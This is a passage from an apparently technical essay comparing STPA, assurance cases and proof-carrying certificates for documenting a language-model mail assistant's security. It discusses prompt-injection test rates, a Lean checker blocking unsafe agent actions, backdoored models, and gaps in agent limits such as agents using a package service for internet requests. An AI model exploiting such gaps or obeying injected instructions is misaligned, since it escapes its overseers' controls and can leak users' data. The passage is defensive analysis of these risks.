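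Other applications are relevant to the fields for versions and changes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats a data scientist's change to a language model as a control action, which can be missing, wrong or late. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards identified include results attributed to different model versions and a set of written rules that changes between runs.

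*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards must always match the capabilities of the deployed model. If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. After a model update, the mail assistant could meet this constraint by requiring approval for every reply until the team has repeated its attack tests.

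Some of this work has been applied only to hypothetical systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), for instance, analyses an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent searches chats for bomb threats.

### Arguing from evidence with assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined purpose in a defined environment. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains how a team builds one by splitting a claim into smaller claims until it can support each with evidence. The practice is spreading from safety to security, and the car industry's ISO 21434 standard now requires such arguments.

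For the mail assistant in the record, the main claim might be that no outsider can obtain a contract without the employee's approval. The team could split it into three:

1. Every reply passes through the checking code. Evidence: a code review and attempts to reach the mail server by other routes.
2. The code holds every attachment until the employee approves it. Evidence: a code review and tests.
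3. The model never pastes a contract's text into a reply because an outsider told it to. Evidence: the attack test, in which 3% of runs produced an unwanted reply.

The evidence for the third claim doesn't support the word "never", so the main claim fails. The company can weaken that claim or extend the approval step to all replies to outsiders. The company can also see from the argument that a model update would leave the third claim without evidence, while the other two would still stand because they don't depend on the model.

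*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume the system and evidence are fairly stable and that people manage changes. For agents, it recommends also tracking the authority people have delegated, changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that invalidate the argument. These items largely match the fields of the record.

A team that writes an assurance case still needs STRIDE or STPA to find threats, because someone has to identify pasted text as a possible threat before the team can make a claim about it.

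### Checking the output with proof-carrying certificates

With a proof-carrying certificate, a company doesn't have to trust the component that produced a result. *ProofSketcher* (2026) traces the idea to proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted producer supplies a program together with a proof that a small, trusted checker can verify. Similarly, some programs that solve logic problems supply a proof when they report that no solution exists, and a much simpler program checks it. A language model could be the untrusted producer.

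This works only for tasks with a formal definition of a correct result. A checker can confirm that a proposed meeting time is free in every calendar, that an invoice adds up, that a mathematical proof is valid or that every recipient of a contract is on its list of readers. It can't confirm that a summary is fair or that the employee would have wanted the reply. Even the contract check depends on someone keeping the list of readers correct.

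*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the idea to agents. The model proposes an action, and a program based on the proof assistant Lean checks one condition before the action and another afterwards. For example, the agent may delete a draft only if it is over 30 days old, belongs to the user and lies in a permitted folder. Checking the certificate does not require the model's weights or system prompt.

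Koomullil tested the check that runs before each action by inserting 18 unsafe actions into an agent's work on a file system. The Lean-based check blocked 12 of them, short of the 95% target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. Neither blocked any of six legitimate actions that changed or deleted files. The checker worked correctly, but its rules allowed six actions that Koomullil considered unsafe. Five were deletions within a permitted limit, and one moved a recently changed file, which the rule for moving files did not forbid.

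The trial was small, and one industry researcher chose both the rules and the attacks. He had planned to use prompt injection, but the agent's model, GPT-5, ignored more than 95% of the injections in a preliminary check, so he inserted the actions directly. The test therefore measures the checker's performance, not how often an attacker would get the agent to take such actions.

Koomullil also proposes an "assurance card" to accompany each answer. It would contain fingerprints of the model version and system prompt, the conditions under which the card applies, an expiry time and a list of unverified parts. The card is close to the record for the mail assistant, but it has no field for an attack success rate, and Koomullil has not yet built it into his software.

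Some certificates contain measurements rather than proofs. *BlockCert* (2025) makes this distinction for its own certificates, which apply to one saved version of a model and one set of prompts and guarantee nothing about other inputs. *GenOS* (2026) proposes a certificate for replacing a prompt, model, tool or agent. The certificate limits how far the replacement's behaviour may differ at each stage and gives the probability that at least one of these limits is wrong. If two adjoining certificates each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that either is wrong is at most 2%. With such a certificate, a model update might not void the whole record, but limits estimated from ordinary mail would not hold for messages written by an attacker.

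### Comparing the candidates

| Requirement | Annotated data-flow diagram | STPA | Assurance case | Proof-carrying certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions each input may carry | Yes, if the same for every request | As a constraint | As a claim | If a formal rule covers it |
| Most the component may do | Yes | Yes, as control actions | As a claim | Yes, and software enforces it |
| Measured behaviour under attack | As a note, from separate tests | No | Yes, as evidence | No |
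| Version and configuration | Yes | Only where a mix-up is a hazard | Yes, as a condition of the claim | Yes, in Koomullil's proposed card |
| Changes that void the record | As a list | Yes, as constraints on changes | Yes, if the team maintains it | Partly, through an expiry time |
| Harms that need no attacker | One question per action | Yes | Only if someone makes a claim about them | Only those a formal rule can describe |
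| Helps to find threats | Yes | Yes | No | No |

STPA is the only alternative to the data-flow diagram that helps a team find threats, and it is better at finding harms that involve no attacker. But it starts from its own drawing, so a team that adopts it adds a second method rather than extending STRIDE. Assurance cases and certificates are useful later, when the team has to justify or enforce a decision.

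### The objection that nobody would use it

A method that meets all these requirements may be too much work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions, which can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same rate, the two actions of the mail assistant's model, saving a note and sending a reply, would lead to eight unsafe actions and 32 scenarios, while the STRIDE table has six candidate threats. Google writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that it needs more trained experts to use STPA widely. Since practitioners already prefer light methods, many teams would probably leave most of the record blank.

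Google's results are one reply. Its engineers report that each analysis took weeks of work, and that they found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems before any caused an outage. The Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* adds that the company is adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. But Google is reporting on its own programme, and mainly on outages rather than attacks. A firm with one mail assistant also lacks Google's specialists and has less to lose.

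A better reply is that most teams need only a small part of this. Ordinary components need no record, and the language model's settings already show its version and tools. Filling in the measured behaviour takes the most work, but the team can decide how much to test by how bad the worst case would be. A model that only suggests subject lines to the employee, for example, needs little testing.

The team can borrow just STPA's four ways in which an action can be unsafe and apply them to the model's own actions. For the mail assistant, the team would then have eight questions instead of the two about wrong output, in addition to the 61 candidate threats. The method keeps its structure because these questions apply only to learned components.

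Language models can also help, since *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at going through a checklist of unsafe actions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* notes that a tampered system description can mislead such a tool, so the team would still have to check the results.

### The objection that only limits are worth modelling

The other objection is that no design-time analysis can represent what a component will do when its behaviour depends on the meaning of its input. On this view, describing the model's behaviour is wasted effort, and the team should model only the limits on its effects.

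*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes much of the case for this view. It treats the model as untrusted and argues that security should hold even if the model has a backdoor. Limits also have an advantage over instructions to the model because removing one permission never restores another, as long as the enforcement works. Litvak's phishing tests showed that instructions are less predictable.

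The objection is right for actions that must never happen, and a team should not rely on an attack success rate for those, however low. But someone still has to set the limits. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on meaning, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that there is no established way to translate such rules reliably into a form software can enforce. If the company forbids all replies to outsiders, the assistant is safe but much less useful. Whether the company should let the assistant confirm delivery dates without approval depends on the model's behaviour, and the team has to measure how often it gets dates wrong and how easily a stranger can mislead it.

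A model can also do harm within its limits, for example by sending a customer the invented returns policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats preventing such inventions as out of scope, but the company has to deal with them.

Limits can also have gaps, as the ping command showed. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were supposed to use a shared service only to fetch software packages, but the service could also make internet requests for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to poor implementation and maintains that limits can work. Even if so, a team can't be certain its own limits are complete. If they have a gap, a model that resists most injections still makes an attack less likely to succeed, so there is good reason to keep measuring the model's behaviour.
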